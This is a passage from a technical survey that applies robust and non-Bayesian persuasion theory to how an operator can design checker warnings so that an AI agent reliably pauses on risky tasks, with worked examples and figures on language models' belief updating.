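An operator that cannot measure its agent's update rule, or expects the rule to change with the next version, can look for a policy that works in the worst case. The policy's guarantee depends on which rules the operator can exclude, and an operator that can exclude none gets no guarantee.

### No restriction on the rule

Suppose the receiver may follow any update rule, meaning any mapping from the prior, the signaling policy and the message to a belief. Every policy then guarantees the sender exactly the payoff from the worst action, for the sender, that the receiver would take at some belief. No policy can guarantee more, because one permitted rule assigns a belief that leads to this action to every message under every policy. In the pause example, that rule assigns a risk of zero to every message, so the agent never pauses.

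If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, as it would for an operator that dislikes needless pauses, the worst action is the one with the lowest expected payoff under the prior. The safest policy is then to reveal nothing, because information lets the worst action differ from message to message, which can only lower the sender's guaranteed payoff.

Staying silent doesn't avoid the problem, because an update rule may assign the worst belief to an empty message too. de Clippel and Zhang distinguish between sending nothing, which leaves the receiver at its prior, and sending an uninformative message, which may still change a biased receiver's belief. The difference would matter to an operator whose agent started from a belief of 0.6 and paused by default. If the operator switched the checker off, the agent would always pause, as long as it did not read an empty warning field as reassurance.

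The impossibility holds even if we exclude perverse update rules. The stubborn receiver's belief never moves in the wrong direction, yet the receiver never pauses. The operator therefore needs a lower bound on how far warnings raise the agent's belief, not just the knowledge that they raise it.

### A nearly Bayesian receiver

One way to get such a bound is to assume that the receiver tries to follow Bayes' rule and makes limited mistakes. de Clippel and Zhang let its belief lie anywhere within a distance ε of the Bayesian posterior ν. They replace the sender's payoff at ν with the lowest payoff at any belief in that range,

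v_ε(ν) = min v(ν′), over all ν′ within ε of ν,

and concavify v_ε instead of v. The result is the best payoff that the sender can guarantee.

In the pause example v_ε is a step function, like v, but the step lies at 0.5 + ε. A warning has to bring the Bayesian posterior that high for the agent to pause whatever mistake it makes, so the guaranteed pause rate is

0.2 / (0.5 + ε).

At ε = 0.1 the guarantee is 33%, and the checker can give false alarms on a sixth of the safe tasks. At ε = 0.5 the guarantee is 20%, and the checker must give no false alarms. For larger ε the guarantee is zero, because even an agent that ought to be certain of the risk might assign it a probability below 0.5.

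An operator that plans for small mistakes loses little from them. Starting from zero, each percentage point of possible error lowers the pause rate by about 0.8 points.

The ε needed for a language model depends on what the operator holds fixed. Small rewordings moved the estimates of Li and colleagues' smallest models by at most about five points, but in the poker experiment Llama-3.1-70B's average probability for a weak hand was 49 points from the Bayesian reference. With an average error that large, the largest error is probably above 50 points, in which case no warning policy can guarantee even one pause.

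The guarantee also depends on how the operator measures error. If it bounds the error in log odds by some number δ, instead of bounding it in probability, the guaranteed pause rate is 0.2 × (1 + e^−δ), which stays above 20% however large δ is. This is because a warning that proves the risk makes the log odds infinite, and no finite error can undo that. The result assumes that the agent never doubts such a warning, which is a strong assumption about models that discount what "someone said".

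Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, work out the same idea for a receiver that has to estimate a quantity. In their opening example, the state x is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to equal kx, for some fixed k, and loses the squared distance between the two. If the receiver is Bayesian and arrives at the estimate x̂, the expected loss is

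k²n + (1 − 2k) E‖x̂‖².

The sender should therefore reveal everything if k is above 1/2 and nothing if k is below it. If the estimate can also be off by up to ε in any direction, the worst case adds

ε² + 2ε |1 − k| E‖x̂‖.

The more the sender reveals, the further the estimates lie from zero on average, so unless k is exactly 1, disclosure now has a drawback as well as a benefit.

Linear policies send x itself or a scaled and noisy version of it. For a single number x and k = 2/3, the best linear policy is full disclosure when ε is below about 0.63 standard deviations and silence when ε is above that. A threshold policy that reveals x only when it is more than 2ε from zero beats silence at any ε. The benefit of revealing x grows with the square of x, while the penalty grows only in proportion to x, so large values are worth revealing even to a receiver that may misjudge them.

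For the wider class of problems with quadratic losses, Massicot and Langbort find a policy whose worst-case loss is at most twice the lowest possible, though they can't compute the best policy exactly. When the possible errors are all scaled up by the same factor, the sender using their policy reveals the same number of dimensions of the state or fewer. They conclude that a sender shares less with a receiver that departs further from Bayes' rule, and that this leaves the receiver worse off.

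In the pause example, by contrast, greater uncertainty at first leads the operator to reveal more. As ε rises from 0 to 0.5, the operator has to remove false alarms, so its warnings become more informative. The error rate of an agent that in fact follows Bayes' rule then falls from 20% of tasks to none. The two cases differ because of their payoffs. Massicot and Langbort's sender incurs a loss from possible errors in every estimate it induces, and the loss is greater when the estimate is large. The operator loses only when a belief misses the threshold, and stronger evidence moves the belief safely past it.

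### A known family of rules

An operator may know the form of its agent's rule without knowing how strong the bias is. Suppose the agent moves only a fraction α of the way from its prior to the Bayesian posterior:

belief = 0.2 + α (ν − 0.2)

Economists call this conservative Bayesianism. The agent pauses if this belief is at least 0.5, which requires a Bayesian posterior of

ν = 0.2 + 0.3 / α.

A higher α only raises the belief after a warning, so a policy that works for the lowest α in the family works for all of them. If α may be anything from 0.5 to 1, the safe posterior is 0.8 and the guaranteed pause rate is 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. An agent that turns out to be fully Bayesian also pauses on 25% of tasks, though the operator could have raised that to 40% by knowing the agent was Bayesian in advance.

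| What the operator knows | Safe posterior | False alarms on safe tasks | Guaranteed pause rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent follows Bayes' rule | 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| its belief is within 0.1 of the Bayesian posterior | 0.6 | 16.7% | 33% |
| its belief is within 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.25% | 25% |
| its belief is within 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| α is at least 0.75 | 0.6 | 16.7% | 33% |
| α is at least 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.25% | 25% |
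| α is at least 0.375 | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| nothing | none | – | 0% |

If α is below 0.375, no single message works. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) states more generally that, after one message, a conservative receiver keeps at least 1 − α of its prior probability for every state. With α = 0.3, the agent's belief that the task is safe can't drop below 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, even if the checker has proved that the task is unsafe.

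The table also assumes a perfect checker. If the checker always falsely flags at least 2% of safe tasks, the Bayesian posterior can rise only to about 0.93. The sender can then guarantee pauses only if ε is at most 0.43 or α is at least 0.41.

Sending the message again can overcome the limit on α. Azrieli and Das let the sender send several messages in a row, and assume that the receiver starts each update from its current belief. An agent with α = 0.25 reaches 0.4 after one honest warning and 0.55 after two, so it pauses. It also never becomes certain that a task is safe, so a later warning can still make it pause. With α = 0.5, a message that proves the task safe lowers the agent's belief only to 0.1. Suppose the checker's policy is to follow up with a warning on every risky task and one in 81 safe ones. That warning raises the agent's belief to 0.5, and the operator gains pauses on another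 0.9% of tasks. Azrieli and Das prove that the sender can always gain in this way from conservative receivers when there are two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state. Sending more messages doesn't help with a Bayesian receiver, whose belief stays at zero once it has learned that a task is safe.

An operator might instead put probabilities on the possible rules. De Clippel and Zhang show that concavification still works if the sender averages its payoff at each Bayesian posterior over the rules. If the operator thinks the agent is Bayesian with probability 0.7 and has α = 0.5 with probability 0.3, the 25% policy gives an average pause rate of 0.7 × 40% = 28%, compared with 25% for the safe policy. The actual rate under the 25% policy would be either 40% or zero, depending on the agent's rule. The 25% policy has the higher average whenever the probability that the agent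 is Bayesian exceeds 62.5%, but an operator facing an unreleased model may have little basis for estimating that probability.

### Distortion functions

The linear rule is convenient because the agent's belief depends only on its prior and the Bayesian posterior ν. The sender can therefore choose among distributions of Bayesian posteriors, as it would for a Bayesian agent, and work out what the agent will believe at each posterior. If the distortion function D maps ν to the agent's belief, the sender concavifies v(D(ν)) instead of v(ν).

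de Clippel and Zhang prove that such a function exists exactly when, for a given prior, the belief after a message depends only on the message's likelihood ratios: how much more probable it is in one state than in another. The name of the message, how often it comes and what else the checker might have sent must make no difference. Suppose one policy sends a red warning for every risky task and 25% of safe ones, and another sends an amber warning for 40% of risky tasks and 10% of safe ones. Both warnings are four times as likely for a risky task, so an agent with a distortion function must hold the same belief after either.

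A standard example is a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. In odds form, with one exponent for the prior and another for the evidence, it is

agent's odds = (prior odds)^γ × (likelihood ratio)^β.

An agent with γ below 1 neglects the base rate, and one with β below 1 underreacts to evidence. Bayes' rule has both exponents equal to 1, which makes the likelihood ratio equal to the Bayesian odds divided by the prior odds. Substituting that into Grether's rule gives the distortion function:

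agent's odds = (prior odds)^(γ − β) × (Bayesian odds)^β

In the pause example, the prior odds are 1/4 and the agent pauses at odds of 1, so a warning needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4^(γ/β). An operator that knows only that γ is at most 1.5 and β at least 0.5 has to plan for a ratio of 4³ = 64. Its checker can give false alarms on one safe task in 64, which guarantees a pause rate of 21.25%. In this family, unlike the linear one, the operator can always guarantee at least the 20% pause rate from honest warnings, because a warning that proves a task unsafe convinces the agent however small β is.

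Many other biases have a distortion function, including a wrong prior and overweighting small probabilities when acting. De Clippel and Zhang also describe some that don't. One receiver stops paying attention when a policy has too many possible messages. Another reads a report section by section, draws a conclusion from each section and averages the conclusions. A third treats several copies of the same evidence as independent.

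Language models also fail the condition. A record of coin tosses and a summary of its counts have the same likelihood ratios, but most of the models Li and colleagues tested weighed them differently. In both small and larger models, sixteen new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave them as a count as when it listed them one by one. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* reports that models of every size departed from Bayesian updating even when the prompt told them to follow it.

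An operator that always uses one format can test for a distortion function by sending red and amber warnings like those above and comparing the agent's beliefs. If the format has to vary, the operator can replace the function with a set. For each Bayesian posterior, it collects the beliefs that the agent reaches across formats and plans for the one that is worst for the operator. The simplest such set is de Clippel and Zhang's range of width ε. Concavification still works, but the guarantee covers only beliefs inside the set, and a set built from experiments gives no assurance about formats or model versions that the operator did not try.

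Even a distortion function that is correct for one message does not determine the receiver's belief after two. Kobayashi (2026) shows in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that, under mild conditions, the sender can ignore timing in every problem only if the receiver's rule is divisible. A rule is divisible if it leads to the same belief whether the receiver takes in several messages together or one after another. Grether's rule is divisible when γ = 1, but the linear rule and base-rate neglect are not.

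A single warning policy can get an agent with γ = 0.5 and β = 1 to pause on 60% of tasks. If the operator sends an empty message first, the agent's belief rises from 0.2 to 1/3 without new evidence, and the best policy after that gets it to pause on 77%. An AI agent usually reads many messages in one context, so an operator that tested its warnings one at a time could overestimate or underestimate their effect in use.

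### Recommending an action

If the receiver is Bayesian, the sender loses nothing by having the checker leave out the evidence and send only "pause" or "go ahead". When two messages both lead the receiver to pause, merging them produces a belief between the two original ones, and pausing is still the best action there. Economists call this result the revelation principle, and de Clippel and Zhang show that it can fail for non-Bayesian receivers.

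For example, suppose there are two kinds of risky task, those that would leak data and those that would delete files, each with a probability of 0.1. The agent overreacts by squaring every likelihood, which is Grether's rule with γ = 1 and β = 2, the rule in de Clippel and Zhang's counterexample. The checker sends a leak warning for every leaking task, a deletion warning for every deleting task, and each warning for 30% of the safe tasks.

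After a leak warning, the agent gives a leak a weight of 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 and safety a weight of 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072. Its belief that the task is risky is 0.58, so it pauses. Suppose the sender instead merges the two warnings into one recommendation to pause, sent for every risky task and 60% of the safe ones. The weights become 0.2 × 1² = 0.2 for risk and 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.288 for safety, so the belief is 0.41 and the agent goes ahead. The agent pauses on 68% of tasks with the separate warnings and on none with the merged recommendation.

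The opposite design works better for an agent that underreacts, with β = 0.5. Separate warnings can get it to pause on at most 22.5% of tasks, and a single general warning on 25%. The operator therefore has to know whether its agent overreacts or underreacts before deciding how specific the warnings should be.

Recommendations are safe if the distortion function maps straight lines to straight lines, as the linear rule does. With only two states, they are safe whenever a higher Bayesian posterior never lowers the receiver's belief, so the checker in the original pause example loses nothing by using only two messages with such an agent. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* reports that the principle also fails for a Bayesian receiver that only approximately optimizes its action.

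### Is there a hardest receiver?

If one receiver in the set were harder to persuade than all the others, the operator could design only for that one. In the linear family, the slowest agent was the hardest to persuade because the operator wanted only pauses. But de Clippel and Zhang prove that update rules can't be ranked this way in general. For any two different rules with invertible distortion functions, even if one is Bayes' rule, the sender does better with one under some payoffs and with the other under different payoffs.

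In their example, an employee, Abe, investigates a new venture for his manager. She drops the venture if the news is bad, gives it to Abe if the news is good, and gives it to his colleague Bob if the news is so good that she thinks success is at least 80% likely. Abe gains 1 if he runs a success, loses 2 if he runs a failure, and gets nothing otherwise. He therefore wants to run the venture only when it is likely to succeed, but he has to avoid making it look too good. With a Bayesian manager, his best policy gives him an expected payoff of 0.25. With a manager who moves only 90% of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior, his expected payoff rises to 0.3, because he can find out more about the venture without losing it to Bob.

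An operator would be in Abe's position if it wanted its agent to pause tasks but never abandon them, and the agent abandoned a task at a belief of 0.9 or more. Suppose the agent is either Bayesian or slow to update, with α = 0.4. The slow agent pauses only if a warning raises the Bayesian posterior to at least 0.95, but the Bayesian agent would then abandon the task. Every warning therefore fails with at least one of the two.

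The operator can still guarantee pauses on 13.8% of tasks, whether the agent is slow or Bayesian, by sending two kinds of warning. It sends a strong warning, with a posterior of 0.95, on 13.8% of tasks and a weak one, with a posterior of 0.5, on another 13.8%. The slow agent pauses after the strong warnings, and the Bayesian agent pauses after the weak ones.

Taking the worst case separately for each message would have missed this, because either warning, looked at alone, might fail. Massicot and Langbort distinguish the two calculations:

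worst case for each message = average over messages of [ lowest payoff over the rules ]

worst case for the whole policy = lowest over the rules of [ average payoff over messages ]

What a sender can guarantee when the receiver's rule may change between messages never exceeds what it can guarantee when the rule is unknown but fixed. An operator that knows an agent is consistent can therefore sometimes guarantee more, even without knowing which rule the agent follows. The first guarantee is arguably too conservative for a receiver with a fixed rule, but it suits one that might switch rules between messages. Qwen3-235B looks more like a receiver that switches, since it ignored new tosses in most runs but not in others.

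### Does more information help the receiver?

A Bayesian never loses by getting more information before it decides, since it can always ignore it. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell defined one source as more informative than another if every Bayesian does at least as well with it in every decision. Non-Bayesian receivers can do worse with the more informative source.

Under the policy that is safe for the agent with α = 0.5, a warning comes on 25% of tasks and makes the Bayesian posterior 0.8. The agent pauses after every warning and errs on 5% of tasks, always by pausing needlessly. If the operator improves the checker so that it labels half of its warnings "severe" (posterior 0.9) and the other half "moderate" (posterior 0.7), the agent's beliefs are 0.55 and 0.45, so it goes ahead after a moderate warning. Its pause rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, and its error rate doubles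 to 10%. A Bayesian agent would pause after both kinds of warning and still err on 5% of tasks.

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a similar example and proves how general the problem is. Among rules with a distortion function, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never hurts and that a strictly more informative source, in Blackwell's sense, helps in at least one decision. Without the second requirement, there is an exception when there are only two states. A receiver can follow Bayes' rule between a fixed floor and ceiling and never hold a belief outside them. More information never hurts such a receiver, though some of it is wasted. The moderate underreaction that many language models show doesn't fit this exception, so an operator can't assume that a finer risk score will improve its agent's decisions.

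The direction of the bias determines the worst possible outcome. Whitmeyer cites earlier results that a receiver whose belief lies between its prior and the Bayesian posterior is never worse off with information than without it. The agent that went ahead after moderate warnings lost part of the checker's benefit, but its error rate was still below the 20% it would have had without a checker.

An overreacting receiver has no such protection, and in some decisions its losses have no limit. Suppose the agent squares likelihoods and the checker gives false alarms on half of the safe tasks. After a warning, the Bayesian probability that the task is unsafe is only 1/3, but the agent believes it is 0.5, so it pauses after every warning, which means on 60% of tasks. It errs on 40% of all tasks, twice as many as with no checker. The operator, which wants pauses, would choose this policy. The 2022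 published version of de Clippel and Zhang's paper keeps the working paper's treatment of robust persuasion and adds an analysis of when persuasion harms the receiver.

The agent itself would not notice the harm. Whitmeyer also considers a receiver that judges information by its own distorted beliefs. To that receiver, having information always looks at least as good as having none, because it abandons its default action after a message only when the new action looks better under its new belief. An overreacting agent will therefore rate warnings as useful whether or not they improve its decisions. To find out whether they do, the operator has to compare those decisions with what the tasks turned out to be.

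## Do guarantees against other unknowns carry over to an AI receiver?

Most research on robust persuasion assumes that the receiver follows Bayes' rule and treats something else about it as unknown: what else it knows, what it believed beforehand, how carefully it chooses or what it wants. An operator can use such a result only if its agent behaves like some receiver that the result covers. Even an agent that updates badly may act exactly as a Bayesian with an odd prior would, in which case a guarantee that holds for that prior also covers the agent.

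### Information from elsewhere

After reading a warning, an agent can open the files, search the web or ask another model. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2021) studies a sender that can't rule out such further learning. The receiver follows Bayes' rule, starts from the correct prior and knows the sender's policy. Another source may give the receiver any further information about the state, and may choose what to reveal after seeing the sender's message. The sender first keeps only the policies that give it the highest payoff against the most damaging source. Among these, it picks the one that does best if its own best guess about what the receiver will learn is right, for example that the receiver learns nothing else.

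Under the 25% policy, a warning brings the agent's belief to exactly 0.5. Suppose another source identifies 1% of the risky tasks and is otherwise silent. The agent pauses on the tasks it identifies. On the other tasks with warnings, the source's silence lowers the agent's belief to 0.99/1.99, or about 0.497, so the agent goes ahead. The pause rate falls from 40% to 0.2%. A source that identifies fewer tasks would bring the pause rate closer to zero, so the policy doesn't guarantee any pause rate above zero.

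A safety margin helps, but less than it did against errors in belief. If a warning brings the Bayesian posterior to ν, warnings come on 0.2/ν of tasks. The most damaging source divides those tasks into some that are certainly risky and some where the belief falls just short of 0.5. The beliefs have to average ν, so the certain group makes up 2ν − 1 of the warnings, and the guaranteed pause rate is

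(0.2 / ν) × (2ν − 1) = 0.4 − 0.2 / ν.

The guaranteed pause rate is zero at ν = 0.5, 15% at ν = 0.8 and 20% at ν = 1, where the warnings are honest and fully reveal the state. No policy can guarantee more than 20%, because the other source could always reveal the state itself. When there is no other source, the pause rate is 0.2/ν. The two rates add up to 40%, so raising the guaranteed rate by one point lowers the rate without another source by one point. Dworczak and Pavan also consider a sender that maximizes a weighted average of the worst case and the favourable case. In this example, an operator with that objective should warn honestly if it puts more than half of the weight on the worst case, and use the 25% policy if it puts less than half there.

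For problems with two states, Dworczak and Pavan prove that full disclosure is the only robust policy if, at some belief, the sender would do better by revealing the state. In the pause example, this is true at a belief of 0.3, because the agent goes ahead at that belief but would pause 30% of the time if it learned the truth.

With more states, the sender has to separate only those that another source could exploit. In one example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3, and gives the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. Under the standard solution, the sender reports half of innocent defendants as guilty. The average sentence is then three quarters of the maximum, but nothing is guaranteed. Under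 the robust solution, the sender reveals whether the defendant is innocent but not the grade of the offence. This guarantees as much as full disclosure does, and if nobody else informs the judge, the average sentence is half the maximum, which is higher than under full disclosure. By the same logic, an operator that wants a guarantee should tell its agent truthfully whether a task is risky, but need not say what kind of risk.

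The analysis so far allows for any outside information. Hu and Weng (2018), in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, also find that full disclosure is optimal for a sender that knows nothing about the receiver's private information. When the possible private beliefs all lie close to the prior, they find that the sender's best payoff approaches the standard one as the private information becomes uninformative. In the pause example too, the operator loses far less when the agent's outside information is limited. If the operator knows that the agent's own judgment of a task is right 60% of the time, it can lower the false-alarm rate to 16.7%. A warning then raises the agent's belief to 0.5 even when the task looked safe, and the agent pauses on a third of tasks, compared with a fifth under the 25% policy.

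Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, work out which preferences a sender must have to reason in this way. Their sender fears that leaks may give the receiver a more informative policy than the one the sender chose, and judges each policy by the worst case in a set of possible leaks. The distinctive axiom is that these fears don't depend on which actions are open to the receiver. They also assume that nothing leaks if the sender discloses nothing, which fits an agent that investigates only after a warning but not one that reads every file regardless. Their sender chooses the receiver's options as well as its information, and may gain by removing an action that a leak could lead the receiver to take. An operator could likewise remove the option to abandon a task from an agent that tends to do so when it should pause.

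Agents do look things up, so this uncertainty is realistic. The guarantee's other assumptions, a correct prior and Bayesian updating, are less realistic, but it still holds under one kind of error. If the operator counts only pauses, its result depends on how often each belief follows a warning, not on whether the belief is accurate. Beliefs that scatter around the Bayesian posterior therefore reduce the number of pauses equally whether the scatter comes from real information or from noise. So the guarantee covers an agent whose belief varies between runs, as long as the beliefs average to the right posterior, but not one that is wrong on average, such as the agent that ignored a third of its warnings and averaged 0.4 instead of 0.5.

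### An unknown prior

*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) models a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior. The sender has a reference prior and knows only that the receiver gives each state at least 1 − a times its reference probability, where a measures the sender's ignorance. After the sender commits to a policy, the receiver is assumed to hold the prior in this set that is least favourable to the sender, and to use that same prior for every message.

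If the reference probability of risk is 0.2 and a = 0.1, the agent's prior is at least 0.18. Writing p for the lowest possible prior, the operator can allow false alarms on p / (1 − p) of the safe tasks, and its guaranteed pause rate is

0.2 + 0.8 × p / (1 − p).

That is 37.6% for a = 0.1 and 28.9% for a = 0.5. If a = 1, the set includes an agent that is certain every task is safe, and no warning can change its belief. With two states, the lowest prior is the worst under every policy, so the operator can plan as if the agent had that prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) had already solved the problem for a known prior.

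Kosterina's main results concern a continuous range of states. Suppose the checker gives each task a danger score, and the agent pauses if the expected score is at least w\*. With a known common prior, the best policy warns only about tasks above some cutoff, and always warns about those. When the prior is unknown, the agent may put its spare probability on any score w. This does the most damage where the checker warns often and the score is far below w\*. The best policy evens out the damage by making the probability of a warning inversely proportional to w\* − w. It warns about more kinds of task, but less often about each, and may occasionally warn about completely harmless ones. Greater ignorance of the receiver's prior always hurts the sender and can also hurt the receiver, though the receiver is better off than with a sender that knows the receiver's prior exactly.

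This set covers some of the behaviour of language models. An agent that weighs past tasks as Qwen3-32B does gets a different prior from a full record than from a summary, and an operator that doesn't know which one the agent will read can plan for the lower prior. But the set allows for mistakes only about the prior. It still assumes that the agent updates on the warning exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

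### Maximizing the worst case or minimizing regret

Kosterina's sender considers only the least favourable receiver. In *Persuasion without Priors*, Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025) instead have the sender minimize the largest regret, or loss from not knowing the receiver. The sender need not know the true probability of each state, the receiver's prior or the receiver's threshold for acting.

The last two unknowns reduce to one number. In the pause example this number, λ, is the highest false-alarm rate at which the agent still acts on warnings. An agent with prior β and threshold r has

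λ = β(1 − r) / [r(1 − β)],

or 1 if that is smaller. The familiar agent has λ = 0.25. If the checker's false-alarm rate is x, and the true rate of risky tasks is 0.2, the operator's regret is

- 0.8 × (λ − x) if x is at most λ, because the operator could have sent more false alarms
- 0.2 + 0.8 × λ if x is above λ, because the agent never pauses.

An operator that maximizes the worst case sets x to the lowest λ it thinks possible. To minimize regret, it has to draw x at random from a range, so that regret isn't especially high at any single λ. It can announce the rate it has drawn, or get the same effect by sending graded warnings, where only the more trusting agents act on the weaker warnings. The table applies Parakhonyak and Sobolev's formulas to the pause example, with regret in percentage points.

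| Possible values of λ | Worst-case policy: false alarms | Guaranteed pause rate | Largest regret | Regret policy: average false alarms | Guaranteed pause rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 0 | 25% | 40% | 0 |
| 20–30% | 20% | 36% | 8 | 21% | 29% | 7 |
| 10–40% | 10% | 28% | 24 | 18% | 11% | 17 |
| 0–50% | 0% | 20% | 40 | 22% | 0% | 22 |
| 0–100% | 0% | 20% | 80 | 54% | 0% | 37 |

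The policies differ because the two criteria treat an easily persuaded agent differently. If λ might be anything, honest warnings guarantee pauses on 20% of tasks, but an agent with λ = 1 could have been persuaded to pause on every task, so the regret is 80 points. The regret policy avoids this because it is designed to do well with a trusting agent. It gets no pauses from a very suspicious agent, but no policy could get much more than 20% from one, so the regret there is small. The familiar agent, with λ = 0.25, would pause on only 3% of tasks under this policy.

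The column of average false alarms also shows the result behind Parakhonyak and Sobolev's most surprising conclusion. A little uncertainty makes the sender more truthful, because one false alarm too many would lose it every pause. When the uncertainty is large, the sender would have to give up too much to stay safe against every receiver, so it may lie more than it would to a receiver it knew.

They prove that the largest regret is at most 1/e, about 37 points, if the sender knows either the true probability of the states or that the receiver's prior is correct. If the sender knows neither, regret can reach 57 points, because a high rate of risky tasks may then coincide with an agent that is hard to persuade. An operator that knows λ has no regret even if it doesn't know how common risky tasks are, because the best false-alarm rate is λ however common they are.

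Minimizing regret is reasonable for a seller facing a population of unknown customers, but it's a poor choice for an operator who relies on an agent's pauses to prevent accidents. It gives up a guaranteed 20% to avoid missing pauses that an unusually trusting agent would have made.

The regret formula doesn't depend on why an agent stops acting on warnings at a particular false-alarm rate. The agent that updates its log odds half as far as it should isn't Bayesian, but it pauses at any false-alarm rate up to 6.25%, so it can be treated as an agent with λ = 0.0625. A language model is in the set if it has such a cutoff and acts on honest warnings. The set excludes models that sometimes act on a weaker warning while ignoring a stronger one, and models that doubt even a checker that is never wrong.

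### Nearly optimal choice

A receiver may hold the right belief and still choose a suboptimal action. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* allows any action whose expected payoff to the receiver is within η of the maximum, and assumes the receiver takes the one that is worst for the sender.

In the pause example, let the agent get 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. At a posterior of ν, pausing is better than going ahead by 2ν − 1. A warning therefore has to bring the posterior above (1 + η) / 2, and the operator can get arbitrarily close to a guaranteed pause rate of

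0.4 / (1 + η).

At η = 0.02 this is 39.2%.

The guarantee can also fall to zero. In the paper's example, there are two equally likely states. The sender gains 1 if the receiver takes action A in the first state, and the receiver gains 1 if it takes action B in the second. All other payoffs are 0. Full disclosure gives the sender 0.5 in the standard model, because the receiver is indifferent in the first state and the model assumes it breaks ties in the sender's favour. But B is never worse than A for the receiver, so it may always choose B, and no policy guarantees the sender more than 0. The AI equivalent is an agent that dislikes needless pauses but is indifferent to doing risky tasks without approval, so even a warning that proves the risk gives it no reason to pause.

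The paper excludes such cases with a condition on the receiver's payoffs: every state must have a single best action, and every action must be the single best one in some state. The sender can then repair any policy by occasionally replacing its recommendation with the action that is really best for the receiver. If Δ is the smallest loss from a wrong action in any state and μ_min is the prior probability of the rarest state, the sender loses at most

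η / (μ_min × Δ)

compared with the standard optimum. In the pause example Δ is 1 and μ_min is 0.2, so η = 0.02 gives a limit of 10 points. The actual loss was less than one point, so the general bound can be very cautious.

The same theorem covers a receiver that sometimes chooses arbitrarily, such as the agent that ignored a third of its warnings at random. If the receiver chooses arbitrarily with probability at most δ after each message, the sender loses at most another δ. For that agent, the bound guarantees a pause on only about 7% of tasks (40% minus 33 percentage points), although the agent actually pauses on 27%.

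*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* gives efficient methods for finding the best policy when there are few states or few actions, but proves that no efficient exact method works in general unless P = NP. Even in some problems with only two actions and three states, every policy that just recommends an action gets at most half of the best guaranteed payoff.

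Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, assume random mistakes instead of the least favourable ones. Their receiver follows a model called quantal response, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the pause example, the agent pauses with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−b(2ν − 1)]),

where b measures how rational it is. At b = 0 it tosses a coin, and as b grows it approaches the standard receiver.

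The 25% policy leaves this agent at ν = 0.5, so it pauses on only half of the warnings. Its pause rate is the same as under honest warnings for every finite b, about 20% when b is large. The best policy lies between these two. At b = 5, it gives false alarms on 12% of safe tasks and gets a pause rate of about 26%; at b = 10, the figures are 15% and about 30%. Feng and colleagues prove in general that, for senders whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, a less rational receiver calls for more disclosure.

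For the same senders, an operator that knows nothing about b can provably get at least half of the best possible payoff by using a policy designed for a fully rational receiver. The policy has to identify the remaining states truthfully, as the 25% policy does when it sends no warning. With an almost rational agent, the payoff is close to half of the best possible, since the agent pauses on about 20% of tasks when nearly 40% was possible.

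If the sender's payoff depends on the state, no policy guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum, even with two states. For example, an operator may value a pause more on a risky task than on a safe one. Feng and colleagues recover a guarantee for two states when the sender knows b to within some factor, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to that factor.

Quantal response seems a plausible description of some models, such as GPT-5.5 with its reasoning off, which usually but not always chose the better option. But the theory also requires mistakes to become rare as the stakes rise. A model that correctly reports a wall and then walks into it errs even though one option is clearly better, and a model that skips a warning would skip a stronger one too. Allowing for arbitrary choices with probability δ fits these failures better, provided the operator can estimate δ.

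### Unknown goals

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* considers a sender that knows the receiver's payoff for each action and state only to within a small interval. The paper proves that in typical problems the sender's payoff approaches the standard optimum as the interval shrinks, whether the sender maximizes its worst-case payoff or minimizes regret. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences in the payoffs.

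In one such exception, a job candidate is qualified with probability 0.5. The recruiter can reject the candidate (worth 0 to the candidate), offer a short contract (0.1) or offer a long one (1). The recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate and prefers to reject an unqualified one. However small the interval is, it contains both a recruiter that slightly favours the long contract and one that slightly favours the short contract. With the first recruiter, full disclosure earns the candidate at least 0.5. The second never offers the long contract, so the candidate gets less than 0.1 under any policy.

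The two criteria again lead to different policies. The worst-case policy raises the recruiter's belief only to 0.75, which is enough for a short contract. It secures that contract two thirds of the time, for a payoff of 0.067, compared with the 0.05 that full disclosure would guarantee. For that small gain, the worst-case policy gives up any chance of the long contract, so its regret is at least 0.4, while the regret of full disclosure is below 0.1.

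The problem arises because the long contract is optimal for the recruiter only when the recruiter is certain that the candidate is qualified. The paper's condition for robustness is that some optimal policy uses only actions that are best for the receiver over a range of beliefs. The sender must also be indifferent between such an action and any other that is equally good for the receiver at every belief. The pause example meets the condition because pausing is best at every belief from 0.5 to 1.

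The theorem is reassuring about rounding errors, but it describes what happens as the interval shrinks to nothing. It doesn't give the loss for an interval of a particular width, and an operator's uncertainty about an AI's goals isn't infinitesimal. Weaker models' thresholds shifted when Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision differently, and a new version or fine-tuning could change them further.

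The pause example is simple enough to calculate that loss. If the agent minds a needless pause k times as much as an unapproved risky task, its threshold is k / (1 + k). An operator that knows only an upper limit on k can guarantee a pause rate of

0.2 × (1 + 1/k).

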